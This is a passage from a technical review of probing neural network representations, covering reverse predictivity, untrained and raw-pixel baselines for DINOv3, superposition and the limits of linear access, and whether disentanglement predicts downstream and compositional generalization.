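Here ψ_ω is the feature with random settings ω, such as one choice of w and b, and β_j(ω) is its weight. An actual network has only d such features. Averaging those d with the same weights gives a sampling error, like that of a poll of d people. For k factors, the expected squared error is at most

k K² R² / d

where K is the largest value a feature can take and R measures how complicated the factor is as a function of the image. Ten times as many random features reduce the bound to a tenth. In the limit, linear readability comes free with width.

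R determines how much this matters in practice. A picture's overall brightness is a simple function of its pixels, so a modest number of random features is enough. The position of a small turtle in a crowded scene is a much more complicated function and might require more features than any real encoder has. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether codes of ordinary size are wide enough for the objection to apply.

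### Predicting the code from the factors

Kutluozen and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a linear probe can succeed. In what they call a linear world model, the code is a linear function of the factors plus a small remainder. In a "kernel machine", the factors are readable but make up only a small part of a large, mostly unrelated code. An ordinary probe, from code to factors, can't tell the two apart. They therefore also run the regression in the other direction, an idea they take from Muzellec and Kar, who used it to compare neural networks with brains. Reverse predictivity is

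R²_rev = 1 − E‖c − (Az + μ)‖² / E‖c − E[c]‖²

where A and μ give the best linear prediction of the code from the factors. It is the share of the code's total variance that the factors explain linearly.

An invented ten-dimensional code for the cube shows how the forward and reverse R² can differ. Three dimensions store shape, colour and angle, each with a variance of 1. The other seven store unrelated details of the background, each with a variance of 2. A linear probe predicts the factors perfectly from the code, so the forward R² is 1. The factors account for 3 of the code's total variance of 3 + 14 = 17, so the reverse R² is 3/17, or about 0.18.

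Even an ideal arrangement may not be able to reach 1. Three factors can explain variation in at most three directions, and no three directions contain more variance than the top three principal components, which are the directions in which the code varies most. This gives a ceiling:

C_r = (variance of the top r principal components) / (total variance)

where r is the number of directions in which the factors vary. In the example, the top three components are background details with a variance of 2 each, so the ceiling is 6/17, or 0.35, and the factors reach half of it.

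A second measure, spectral concentration, uses only those top r components. It rescales them to equal variance and averages the share of each component's variance that the factors explain. It is 0 for the cube's code because the top r components contain no information about the cube.

| Variance of each background dimension | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Ceiling | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration |
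|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0 |

The two codes in the table differ only in the units of seven dimensions. Multiplying those dimensions by constants converts one code into the other, so a linear probe without a penalty on its weights would do equally well on both. The reverse measures show how prominent the factors are, which matters when later stages have noise or weight penalties, but they add nothing about which information is available.

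The third test is transfer, meaning that a probe trained on pictures in one visual style must also work on pictures in another style with the same factors. The probe should transfer if the encoder has a general direction for "further left", but not if the probe relies on a pattern specific to one style.

Low scores on these tests rule out a linear world model of the chosen factors, but high scores don't prove one.

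### The same forward score from three networks

In a simulation, Kutluozen and colleagues drew two factors at random from a square, passed them through 256 fixed random cosines, and gave only the resulting values to a small neural network. They left one version of the network untrained and trained two others to output the factors, one of them with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The table gives the results for a network width of 1,024. The last column is for probes trained on the middle of the square and tested nearer the corners and edges.

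| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Forward R² outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.89 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

At a width of around 100, a linear probe could read the factors from the untrained network about as well as from the trained ones. Plotting the untrained network's code against the factors shows the square bent into a saddle, while the code of the network trained with weight decay stays flat and has over 99% of its variance in two directions.

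Reading a factor from a direction with little variance takes large weights. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so it favors codes that give the factors most of their variance. Without weight decay, a network trained only on these two factors still used about a fifth of its code's variance for something else. Training an encoder for general use puts even less pressure on it to become a linear world model, and Kutluozen and colleagues say that one probably shouldn't expect it to.

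### DINOv3 and its untrained twin

Their main test on a real encoder used DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns from images without labels. They drew 10,000 scenes in each of two styles, one with a dolphin and a turtle and the other with two horses. Each scene also contains four people, and the twelve factors are the two position coordinates of each person and animal.

A linear probe recovered these positions from DINOv3's 768-number code with an average R² of 0.88, but predicting the code from the positions gave an R² of only 0.18. The same architecture with random weights scored 0.33 and 0.02. In the underwater style, the trained encoder reached 35% of its ceiling and the untrained one 5%. By these measures, DINOv3 is well above a random network but far below a linear world model.

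The untrained network's forward score of 0.33 is misleadingly low, though. Both probes used ridge regression, which penalises the square of the weights, with the same fixed penalty strength, but the untrained features had 14 to 29 times less variance than the trained ones. With 20 times less variance, a probe needs weights about 4.5 times as large to make the same prediction, which makes the penalty 20 times as large. When Kutluozen and colleagues chose the penalty strength separately for each code by cross-validation, the untrained network's R² doubled to 0.66, while DINOv3's rose only to 0.91. A fair comparison with an untrained baseline therefore requires tuning the penalty strength for both probes.

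The next table shows results with the tuned penalties, averaged over both styles, and adds two comparisons from the same paper. ResNet-50 is an older convolutional network.

| Code | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, trained | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| DINOv3, untrained | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-50, trained | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| ResNet-50, untrained | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
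| Raw pixels, 32 by 32 | 0.995 | 0.17 | 0.42 |

The last row weakens the favourable half of the conclusion about DINOv3. The positions were almost perfectly readable from small versions of the pictures without any encoder, and the pixels reached a larger share of their ceiling than DINOv3 did. Each person and animal stays in its own lane, so a position is close to a weighted sum of the pixels in that lane. DINOv3 seems to have much more linear structure than its untrained version, but it has mostly preserved structure that was already in the pixels. The results for ResNet-50 support the same conclusion, although Kutluozen and colleagues leave it out of their counts because its untrained version uses uncalibrated normalisation settings. Experimenters should report both the untrained network and the pixels as baselines, since an untrained network can make information harder to read than it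 was in the image.

Kutluozen and colleagues consider transfer the strongest evidence that training adds something general. With a code that averages over the parts of the image, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles for the trained encoder, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one. The trained encoder's lead stayed at about 0.4, but its own drop was still large. With its usual summary code, the R² across styles was 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other, even after rescaling the probe's output to suit the new style. For CLIP, an encoder trained on images with captions, the correlation across styles was 0.31 before training and 0.34 after.

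Within the DINOv3 family, the largest model had a higher forward R² than the smallest (0.91 against 0.86) but a lower reverse R² (0.17 against 0.26). The lower reverse R² is not a fault, since a larger encoder probably represents more things, and any twelve of them then make up a smaller share of its representation. The scenes also vary in which way people face and in their skin colour, and the reverse measure counts this variation as unexplained.

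### Simple pictures favour untrained encoders

The reverse measures gave mixed results on the standard benchmarks. The table compares DINOv3 with its untrained version. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, and the factors here are 40 yes-or-no attributes.

| Images | Forward R², trained / untrained | Reverse R², trained / untrained | Share of ceiling, trained / untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
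| dSprites | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |
| MPI3D, realistic renderings | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |
| CelebA | 0.39 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.07 | 0.28 / 0.07 |

On dSprites, the untrained network had a worse forward score but a far better reverse score. Kutluozen and colleagues attribute this to the images, which show a single object against a plain background, so the object's position, size and colour account for most of the variation in the pixels. On 3D Shapes, the factors explain 84% of the variance of the raw pixels. If an untrained network's representation stays close to its input, the factors also account for most of the variation in that representation, even though the network has learned nothing.

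The results also depend on how the experimenter codes the factors. On 3D Shapes, DINOv3's reverse R² was 0.56 lower than the untrained network's when angles were coded as a sine and a cosine and the object's shape was left out, but 0.08 higher when every factor was coded as a plain number. This change in coding reversed the sign of two of the six comparisons between a transformer and its untrained version. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore warn against treating reverse predictivity as a measure of an encoder's quality. A factor also gets a low score if it is stored faithfully on a curved surface, is rarely active, or varies little.

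Part of the disagreement is about what "linearly represented" should mean. Lee and colleagues propose a definition that specifies the model, layer, factor and dataset, and requires only that some linear readout has a small enough average error. By that definition, a good probe score is enough, and the untrained network in the simulation represents both factors linearly. Lee and colleagues treat the claim that the model uses the information as separate. Kutluozen and colleagues require the factors to dominate the code, a condition almost no useful encoder would meet. Neither definition is wrong, but a paper needs more than the probe score to suggest that training gave a model a linear representation of some factor. At a minimum, the score should be clearly better than those of well-tuned probes on the raw input and on the untrained network.

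### When a linear probe misses a factor

A failed linear probe is not conclusive evidence either, because a factor can be encoded in a form the probe can't fit. In an earlier set of simple drawn faces, Kutluozen and colleagues recovered the nine geometric factors of a single face from DINOv3 with correlations of at least 0.98. With two faces in each picture, no factor had an R² much above 0.45. However, the factors were labeled by whether they belonged to the left or right face, so the labels could jump suddenly when one face passed the other, and the probe had to fit those jumps too. The low R² values are therefore not good evidence that DINOv3 encodes little about a second face.

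The best-studied cause of such failures is superposition, in which a vector encodes more concepts than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explores it in very small networks. Suppose a language model has to encode three concepts, "cat", "snow" and "piano", in two dimensions. It can use three arrows of length 1, spread evenly around a circle:

cat = (1, 0), snow = (−0.5, 0.87), piano = (−0.5, −0.87)

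The activation is the sum of the concept vectors, each multiplied by its concept's strength, which ranges from 0 to 1. At most two concepts are active at once. The experimenter wants to know whether "cat" has a strength above 0.5. The training set has sentences about cats and snow and about snow and pianos, but none about cats and pianos.

The best linear probe for "cat" gives "snow" no weight and outputs the strength of "cat" minus the strength of "piano". This works perfectly on the training sentences because cats and pianos never occur together in them. But for a sentence about a cat on a piano, with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8, the output is 0.1, so the probe fails to detect the cat.

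More training data would not produce a probe that recovers "cat" exactly in every combination. The arrows for the three concepts add up to zero, so any weighted sum must give them values that also add up to zero. If it gives 1 for "cat", it can't give 0 for both of the others.

Yet the activation contains enough information to recover all three strengths. Adding the same amount t to each strength leaves the activation unchanged, so the candidates for this sentence are 0.9 + t for "cat", t for "snow" and 0.8 + t for "piano". A positive t would make all three concepts active, and a negative t would give "snow" a negative strength, so t must be 0. A decoder that has the arrows can find the right answer by searching for a combination of at most two concepts with no negative strengths, but this search is not a linear operation.

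### Linear encoding and linear access

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give the two properties separate definitions. Linear encoding, which they call linear representation, means that the activation is a weighted sum of concept vectors, h = Az. Linear access means that a second matrix B recovers all the concepts within a tolerance ε:

|(BᵀAz)_i − z_i| < ε for every concept i

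The cat, snow and piano code has the first property but lacks the second for small ε. Researchers have often treated the two properties as the same. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) similarly distinguishes features in superposition that a linear decoder can recover from those that require a nonlinear one.

The obstacle to linear access is interference. The probe for concept i also responds a little to every other active concept j, by the amount b_i · a_j. If k concepts are active and each adds at most ε/k, the total stays within ε. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so keeping every overlap below ε/k takes on the order of k²/ε² dimensions, times a logarithm of the number of concepts m. Garg and colleagues prove that one can't do much better:

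linear access: at least of the order of (k² / log k) × log(m/k) dimensions

nonlinear recovery: of the order of k × log(m/k) dimensions are enough

The first result also holds, essentially, for probes with a threshold or a simple activation function added. The second comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering signals with few active components from a small number of measurements. In both cases the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the limit on linear access is how many concepts are active at once.

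*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies the formulas to a million concepts, of which 100 are active at once. It calculates that nonlinear recovery requires about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical transformer has 4,096, which is more than enough for nonlinear recovery but far too few for linear recovery.

These numbers are calculated with the unknown constants in both formulas set to 1, so they illustrate how the formulas grow but aren't real requirements. The lower bound also applies only when ε is greater than √5 × k^1.5/√m. For 100 active concepts out of a million, ε would have to exceed about 2.2, but a probe that always outputs 0 is never off by more than 1, so the theorem doesn't cover the example. With a tolerance of 0.5, it covers up to about 36 active concepts, for which the same formula gives roughly 3,700 dimensions,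 fewer than the transformer has.

The bound is also for the worst case, since one set of probes has to work for every possible combination of k concepts. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, asks instead how often linear decoding succeeds for a given combination when the concept directions are random. Interference from different concepts then partly cancels out, so its total grows with the square root of k instead of k itself. For an overall failure probability δ and no noise, it is enough to have

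d ≥ (2k/ε²) × ln(2m/δ)

The number of dimensions now grows in proportion to k, as it does for nonlinear recovery. But the constants are large enough that, for 100 active concepts out of a million, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 15,000 dimensions. This bound is cautious, so fewer dimensions may be enough. Together, the theorems establish that linear access can fail even when linear encoding holds, but they don't show whether it does at the sizes of actual language models.

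Real concept directions aren't random. Vompa notes that related concepts such as "Christmas" and "December" can have similar directions, so each helps a probe detect the other. This overlap can cause errors when a text is about Christmas in July.

### Tests on new combinations of concepts

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested the cat-and-piano problem on a larger scale. They generated between 50 and 10,000 artificial concepts, only a few of them active at once, and compressed them linearly into fewer dimensions. Each decoder had to determine whether the first concept's strength was above 0.5. The test data consisted of combinations of concepts that were left out of the training data.

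They compared a linear probe on the compressed vectors with two kinds of sparse decoder. Classical sparse coding solves a small optimisation problem for each vector y:

minimise ½‖y − Wh‖² + λ Σ|h_i|

The columns of W are the concept directions, together called the dictionary. The second term favours solutions h with few active concepts. A sparse autoencoder uses a trained encoder to estimate h in one step, without the search. In every case, a linear classifier made the final prediction.

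With the true dictionary, sparse coding reached an accuracy of about 0.97 on the new combinations at every scale, which confirms that the compressed vectors still contained the information. When it learned the dictionary from data, it reached 0.92 with up to 500 concepts, compared with 0.83 for the linear probe. With many more concepts, it learned poor dictionaries and fell behind the probe. The sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the linear probe at any size, and more training data didn't help them. The dictionary was most of the problem for them too, since running the full search with the directions they had learned barely improved the results. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that nonlinear decoders in general make assumptions of their own. In these experiments, the crucial assumption was a good dictionary.

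Barin-Pacela and colleagues then compared methods on real language models, using eight text-classification tasks such as identifying a person's profession from a biography or the topic of a news story. On Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy was 95.8% for sparse coding with a learned dictionary, 95.6% for a linear probe on the raw activations and 94.6% for a sparse autoencoder. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, sparse coding reached 92.4% and the other two 92.2%. The ranking fits their theory, but sparse coding beat the linear probe by only 0.2 percentage points on both models, and the probe's accuracy on Gemma-2-2B left little room for improvement.

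The theory predicts that linear probes fail on new combinations of concepts, but the tasks didn't include any. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text. Their artificial data had superposition built in, and it remains unclear how many concepts are present in real language models but can't be recovered by a linear probe.

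## Does decodability predict performance on new tasks and combinations?

Most people who use a representation want it for tasks beyond recovering factors, such as guiding a robot to a red cube or classifying objects unlike any in the training images. If decodable factors make such tasks easier, probe scores are a way to choose an encoder with little compute. Supporters of modularity expect that encoding the factors separately helps further, especially when a familiar colour and a familiar shape appear together for the first time.

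### Thirty codes and fourteen tasks

Eastwood and colleagues tested whether their explicitness score, E, predicts performance on other tasks. They trained autoencoders, VAEs and β-VAEs on the robotic-arm photographs, with 10 or 50 code dimensions and five random seeds each, which gave 30 codes. They then trained new predictors on 14 made-up tasks. Seven tasks were to predict a weighted sum of the factors, with random weights between 0 and 1, and the other seven were to classify images by whether one factor was above its median. The new predictors were deliberately simple, either linear models or random forests with trees at most ten levels deep.

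The table gives the correlation between each score and the average performance on the 14 tasks. The second number in each cell is the rank correlation.

| Score | Linear predictors | Random forests |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitness (E) | 0.96 / 0.94 | 0.88 / 0.78 |
| Informativeness (I) | 0.47 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.28 |
| Modularity (D) | 0.15 / 0.12 | 0.80 / 0.81 |
| Compactness (C) | about 0.03 / −0.07 | 0.70 / 0.75 |

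(The paper prints 0.28 for C with linear predictors. But it also gives a p-value of 0.9, and correlations of 0.04 and 0.00 for the two kinds of task, so 0.28 is probably a misprint.)

With linear predictors, E was by far the best guide to performance, and D was nearly useless. With random forests, D did about as well as E, which makes sense because trees do best when each factor has its own dimension.

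Part of the result for E follows from the task design, because every task is a weighted sum or a threshold of the same factors that the probes predict. If a linear probe gives good estimates ẑ of the factors z, applying the task's weights M to ẑ gives a good linear solution to the regression task, with error M(z − ẑ). E depends heavily on the linear probe's loss, which is the first point on its curve, so E and task performance measure nearly the same thing. Code size may also contribute to the correlation, since half the codes had 50 dimensions and larger codes tend to be easier to read linearly. The weak correlation for I is little evidence against informativeness, because even the ten-dimensional codes of these three kinds scored close to 1 on I.

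Decodability could easily fail to predict performance on a different task. For example, if the label is 1 for objects that are either red or turned to the left, but not both, a linear predictor fails even when the code consists of the true factors. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that people often assume ease of use carries over from the factors to other tasks, and they suggest measuring ease of use directly for each task.

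In *On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning*, Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues (2021) used much less convenient tasks. They computed each label by passing the true factors through a random neural network with four hidden layers. They made ten such tasks for each of three datasets, froze the encoders and trained a network on the codes for each task. FactorVAE, a VAE that penalises dependence between code dimensions, had the most modular codes of the three encoders. The numbers are root-mean-square errors, so lower is better.

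| Code | dSprites | 3D Shapes | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| True factors | 150.2 | 73.0 | 108.6 |
| Autoencoder | 80.1 | 114.9 | 150.2 |
| VAE | 63.3 | 132.1 | 194.9 |
| FactorVAE | 91.9 | 118.4 | 151.6 |

The plain autoencoder beat FactorVAE on all three datasets, though only narrowly on MPI3D. The true factors, which are perfectly modular, did best on two datasets and worst on dSprites. Because the labels are functions of these factors, the factors contain all the information needed to predict the labels. On dSprites, the functions must have been harder for the networks to learn from that format. Maziarka and colleagues call their results inconclusive, which seems right.

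### Does separation save labels?

A more modest hope is that modular codes let people train predictors with fewer labelled examples. Locatello and colleagues tested this as part of a study of more than 14,000 models, trained with six methods on eight datasets. The task was simply to recover the factors, using logistic regression or boosted trees, which are decision trees trained one after another to correct earlier errors. They trained these predictors on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples and defined

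statistical efficiency = (accuracy with 100 examples) / (accuracy with 10,000 examples)

Most of the modularity and compactness scores correlated with accuracy on the dSprites variants and, to some degree, on 3D Shapes, but the correlation was weak or absent on other datasets, such as Cars3D. Higher scores did not reliably correlate with higher efficiency. The main exception was boosted trees on 3D Shapes, where higher D and mutual information gap scores seemed to improve efficiency.

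The efficiency ratio can rank a poor code above a much better one. A code with accuracies of 30% and 31% gets 0.97, while one with 72% and 90% gets only 0.8. Locatello and colleagues saw this happen with one of their methods. They also warn that the correlation with accuracy might arise because the scores partly capture informativeness, and that few of their models separated the factors well. The study is good evidence against choosing one of these encoders for its modularity score, but weaker evidence about codes that are actually modular.

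They expected separation to matter more for tasks that involve comparing factors. *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2019) had already introduced such a task, modelled on a common type of IQ test. The solver sees a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing and chooses from six possible answers, so guessing is right one time in six. In each row, between one and three factors stay constant. The solver has to notice, for example, that all the objects in a row have the same colour, and pick the answer that continues the pattern.

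In one study, researchers trained 360 encoders on images adapted from dSprites and 3D Shapes, then trained 3,600 reasoning networks on the frozen codes. During the first 20,000 training steps, the reasoning networks' accuracy correlated strongly with two scores that measure modularity by holding one factor fixed and varying the others. The correlation was slightly lower for D and fairly weak for two compactness scores. By 100,000 steps, all these correlations had largely disappeared, and the encoder's reconstruction error, a rough measure of the information it had lost, predicted accuracy better.

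So modular codes sped up learning, and informative codes did better in the end. The early "few samples" phase covers up to 640,000 problems, because each step used 32 new ones. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the experiment on 3D Shapes with encoders trained on pairs of related images, and also found that modular codes helped only at small sample sizes.

The faster learning may be due to separation or to explicitness. Separation could help because, when two objects have the same colour but different shapes, the colour dimensions of a modular code match exactly, whereas every dimension of a mixed code may differ. But the accuracy of logistic regression on single factors also correlated with success, and van Steenkiste and colleagues admit that explicitness might explain the correlation with the modularity scores. They did not compare codes that were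 equally explicit.

### A robot finger and a cube

*The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* (Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues, 2021) is the best attempt at that comparison. They used a robot finger with three joints that has to touch a cube or push it to a target. The seven factors are the three joint angles and the cube's two position coordinates, rotation and colour. They trained 240 encoders on simulated images with eight cube colours, froze them, and then trained 11,520 control policies by trial and error, using only four of the colours. They tested the policies on the other four colours, colours that were also new to the encoder, a sphere, and the real robot.

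On the reaching task, some modularity and compactness scores correlated weakly with success for the four colours that only the encoder had seen, but not for colours new to the encoder. To find the source of the weak correlation, Träuble and colleagues predicted each policy's success from how accurately a small neural network could read the factors from its code. The scores didn't correlate with the difference between actual and predicted success, so among equally readable codes, the more modular ones did no better.

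This is fairly strong evidence, but only against a benefit of separation beyond readability. If separation helps by making factors easier to read, holding readability fixed hides that benefit. Träuble and colleagues also tried penalising the weights in the policy's first layer, which encourages the policy to rely on few code dimensions and so should favour modular codes. The penalty improved performance on new colours, but not especially for modular codes.

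They also trained a small network to read the factors from images with some cube colours and measured its error on images with other colours. This error was a much better predictor of how well the policies performed under the same kind of change, and measuring it takes about a thousandth of the computation needed to train a reaching policy. They used it to select 50 policies for the real robot, and about 80% of these brought the finger within 5 cm of a green or blue cube without further training. A probe's accuracy under new conditions predicts performance under new conditions much better than its accuracy on images like those it was trained on.

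In *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks*, Plachouras, Guinot and colleagues (2025) found that pretrained image and speech models varied substantially in their degree of separation, even when their task performance was similar.

### Combinations missing from training

The argument for modularity is most intuitive for new combinations. If colour and shape occupy separate dimensions, a program that has seen blue cubes and red spheres should handle a blue sphere without difficulty.

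*The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero et al., 2021) tested this with three classes of VAE on dSprites and 3D Shapes. According to *Review of Disentanglement Approaches for Medical Applications* (2022), it concluded that separated codes are easier to interpret and can reduce the number of training examples needed on some tasks, but do not generalise better. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott et al., 2021) tested a wide variety of models on new combinations, on values between those in the training data and on values beyond them. No model succeeded on all three. But when one factor took an unfamiliar value, the models still got most of the other factors right, so the paper calls them "surprisingly modular".

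Mahon and colleagues measured how large the gap can be by leaving a few combinations of shape and size out of the training data and testing predictors only on those. The table shows their results for the β-VAE, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Dataset and factor | Ordinary test images | New combinations, neural network | New combinations, linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, shape | 82 | 0 | 0 |
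| dSprites, size | 66 | 62 | 0 |
| 3D Shapes, shape | 96 | 33 | 14 |
| 3D Shapes, size | 97 | 68 | 25 |
| MPI3D, shape | 91 | 89 | 61 |
| MPI3D, size | 77 | 4 | 0 |

On dSprites, the neural network could still read the size of the new objects but not their shape, and on MPI3D it was the other way round. This is probably because the predictors learned shortcuts. If the training data contain no large hearts, "large" is evidence against "heart", and a predictor that uses this evidence does well on everything except large hearts. The simpler linear predictor never did better than the neural network on new combinations.

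### How a perfect probe can fail

An invented example shows how a factor can be perfectly decodable and still be misread in a new combination. Three codes store colour and shape in two dimensions. A linear probe for colour is trained on the red cube, the blue cube and the red sphere, then tested on the blue sphere.

| Code | Red cube | Blue cube | Red sphere | Blue sphere (new) | Colour the probe outputs |
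|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right angles | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | Blue |
| Slanted | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (−3, 1) | (−2, 1) | Red |
| Bent | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 3) | Red |

If the probe uses the boundary with the widest gap between the two colours, it learns the same rule in all three cases: the object is blue if the first number is above 0.5. This rule is correct for all the training objects but misclassifies the blue sphere in the slanted and bent codes.

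Yet with labels for all four objects, a linear probe can recover both factors perfectly from each of these codes. For the bent code, the rule "blue if twice the first number plus the second is above 1.5" classifies all four objects correctly. An ordinary probe score comes from randomly chosen images that include every combination, so it would be perfect for all three codes and would not reveal a failure on new combinations.

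The first two codes are additive. Going from red to blue adds (1, 0) whatever the shape, so the code of the blue sphere can be calculated from the other three. That calculation works for the slanted code but not the bent one. However, changing a cube to a sphere in the slanted code also moves the object a long way towards the "red" side, and nothing in training required the probe to correct for this. Superposition can cause a similar failure when interference from a concept appears only in new combinations.

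### More data or more combinations?

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, observed the same difference in trained networks. They trained image classifiers from scratch to recognise two factors, such as colour and shape, and controlled how many of the possible pairs appeared in training. With three values per factor and two-thirds of the pairs included, accuracy was close to 100% on familiar pairs. On new pairs, accuracy often fell sharply for one factor, by about 78% for handwritten digits in varying colours, and much less for the other. Training on four times as many images of the same pairs did not close the gap.

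Training on more of the pairs improved accuracy on new ones. When between 25% and 75% of the pairs appeared in training, a linear probe trained on all the pairs could read the factors with 100% accuracy, but the classifier got only 60% to 80% of new pairs right. Above 75%, the codes became close to additive, with nearly perpendicular directions for the two factors, and accuracy on new pairs passed 90% on most datasets. Uselis and colleagues picked the best version of each network by its accuracy on the new pairs, which would normally be improper because it inflates the results, but it makes the failures more convincing because they occurred despite that advantage.

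They also proved that if two factors have n values each, and the vectors for these values are as independent as an additive code allows, a linear classifier can learn to recognise every pair from just two pairs per value. For ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 of the 100 combinations.

The early negative results therefore hold up, but they no longer seem to apply to neural networks in general. Performance on new combinations depends on how the code is arranged and how varied the training combinations are. Even web-scale image collections can lack that variety. In LAION-400M, which has 400 million captioned images, combinations such as "tiny seat" are rare or absent.

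### Pretrained models

In a follow-up, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) studied which codes let linear probes handle new combinations. They proved that, for factors with two values each, a code does so if and only if it is additive, with perpendicular directions for different factors. As in the example above, the smallest training set in the theorem contains one object plus, for each factor, another object that differs from it only in that factor.

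The proof relies on a probe trained by gradient descent tending towards the boundary with the widest gap between classes. It also requires stability, meaning that probes trained on different permitted sets of combinations must assign exactly the same probabilities to every image. This is a strict condition. If the red sphere in the slanted code were at (−0.1, 1) and the blue sphere at (0.9, 1), the directions would not be quite perpendicular, but the probe would still get the right answer. So "requires" in the title describes an ideal that a practical code only has to approximate.

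They then measured how close pretrained encoders come. The encoders included CLIP, the similar SigLIP and three generations of DINO. They trained linear probes on 10% of all combinations and tested them on a different 10%. To measure additivity, they approximated each code as a sum of vectors, one for each of its factor values, and calculated the share of the variance this explained, counting only the directions that the probes use. The share was 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Directions for different factors were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained encoder.

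On all three main datasets, the more additive encoders were more accurate on new combinations. The models also differ in size, training data and other ways, so additivity may partly be a sign of a better encoder. But the correlation, the theorem and the experiments on networks trained from scratch together give good reason to think that additivity itself matters. In the 2025 study, pretrained encoders did better than networks trained from scratch, but their probes still improved as the training set covered more combinations. Probes on DINOv3's code also lost much of their accuracy when the visual style changed.

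The theorem may also explain why modularity scores have predicted so little. Rotating a perfectly modular code by 45 degrees can reduce D to 0, but the factors stay additive and perpendicular, so a linear probe performs just as well on new combinations. Conversely, Eastwood and colleagues' linearly mixed labels have an explicitness of 1 but store all seven factors along almost parallel directions. On this account, neither D nor E measures the right property. However, *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes the link between separation and performance on new combinations as an open debate, and *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still calls it unclear, citing later work by Montero and colleagues in which highly modular models fail when the factors interact.

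For language, the evidence is less direct. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes a 2022 study by Yao and Koller of models that use one network to read a sentence and another to write the output. Probes showed that the first network had the linguistic knowledge needed for new kinds of sentence, so Yao and Koller attributed the models' poor results on those sentences to the second network. *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination* (2025) found that a linear map often connects a language model's outputs for two related prompts, such as a person's city and a person's country, so training on one fact also changes the other. The model infers something true if the map is accurate, but makes something up if the correlation is strong and the map is inaccurate.

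### Telling the two benefits apart

Trained encoders differ in information, ease of readout, separation and often size all at once, so comparing them can't show which property helped. A cleaner experiment would build the codes from known factors. Take several independent factors with ten evenly spaced values each, scale them to a variance of 1, and make four codes:

| | Factors separate | Factors mixed |
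|---|---|---|
| Easy to read linearly | The factors themselves | A rotation of the factors |
| Hard to read linearly | The factors with their ten values in shuffled order | A rotation of the shuffled factors |

All four representations have the same size, information and variance. Shuffling the values makes a factor hard for a linear probe to read but leaves it in its own dimension, while rotating mixes the dimensions without affecting a linear probe. One would then count how many labelled examples different predictors need to reach the same loss, on tasks that include nonlinear functions of the factors and tasks that depend on only one or two of them. Comparing the shuffled and unshuffled versions would measure the benefit of easy readout, and comparing the rotated and unrotated versions would measure the benefit of separation.

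For some predictors, the second difference must be zero. A linear probe with a penalty on its squared weights makes exactly the same predictions from a code and from its rotation, because rotating the weights along with the code changes neither the output nor the penalty. On average, a neural network that starts from normally distributed weights and learns by plain gradient descent also performs equally well on both. Only predictors that favour individual dimensions, such as decision trees or the lasso, can benefit from having each factor in its own dimension. This fits the results of Eastwood and colleagues, in which D predicted the performance of random forests but not of linear predictors.

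To test new combinations, one would add a version with slanted factors, whose directions are not perpendicular, and leave some combinations out of the training data. If linear probes handle the missing combinations equally well with the separate and the rotated factors but fail with the slanted ones, then the probes need perpendicular directions, and giving each factor its own dimension has no further benefit.

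## Does the model use what can be decoded from it?

Many encoders are the first part of a larger model. The later stages turn the code into an output, and they may not use a factor that a probe can decode from it.

Suppose a network classifies objects as cubes or spheres using a two-dimensional code, where c₁ is 1 for a cube and −1 for a sphere, and c₂ is 1 for red and −1 for blue. The network outputs "cube" when 3c₁ + 0c₂ is above zero. A linear probe on the code recovers both shape and colour perfectly. Setting c₂ to 0 for every image changes none of the network's outputs, while reversing the sign of c₁ changes all of them. These interventions show that the network uses shape and ignores colour, which can't be determined from the probe's accuracy.

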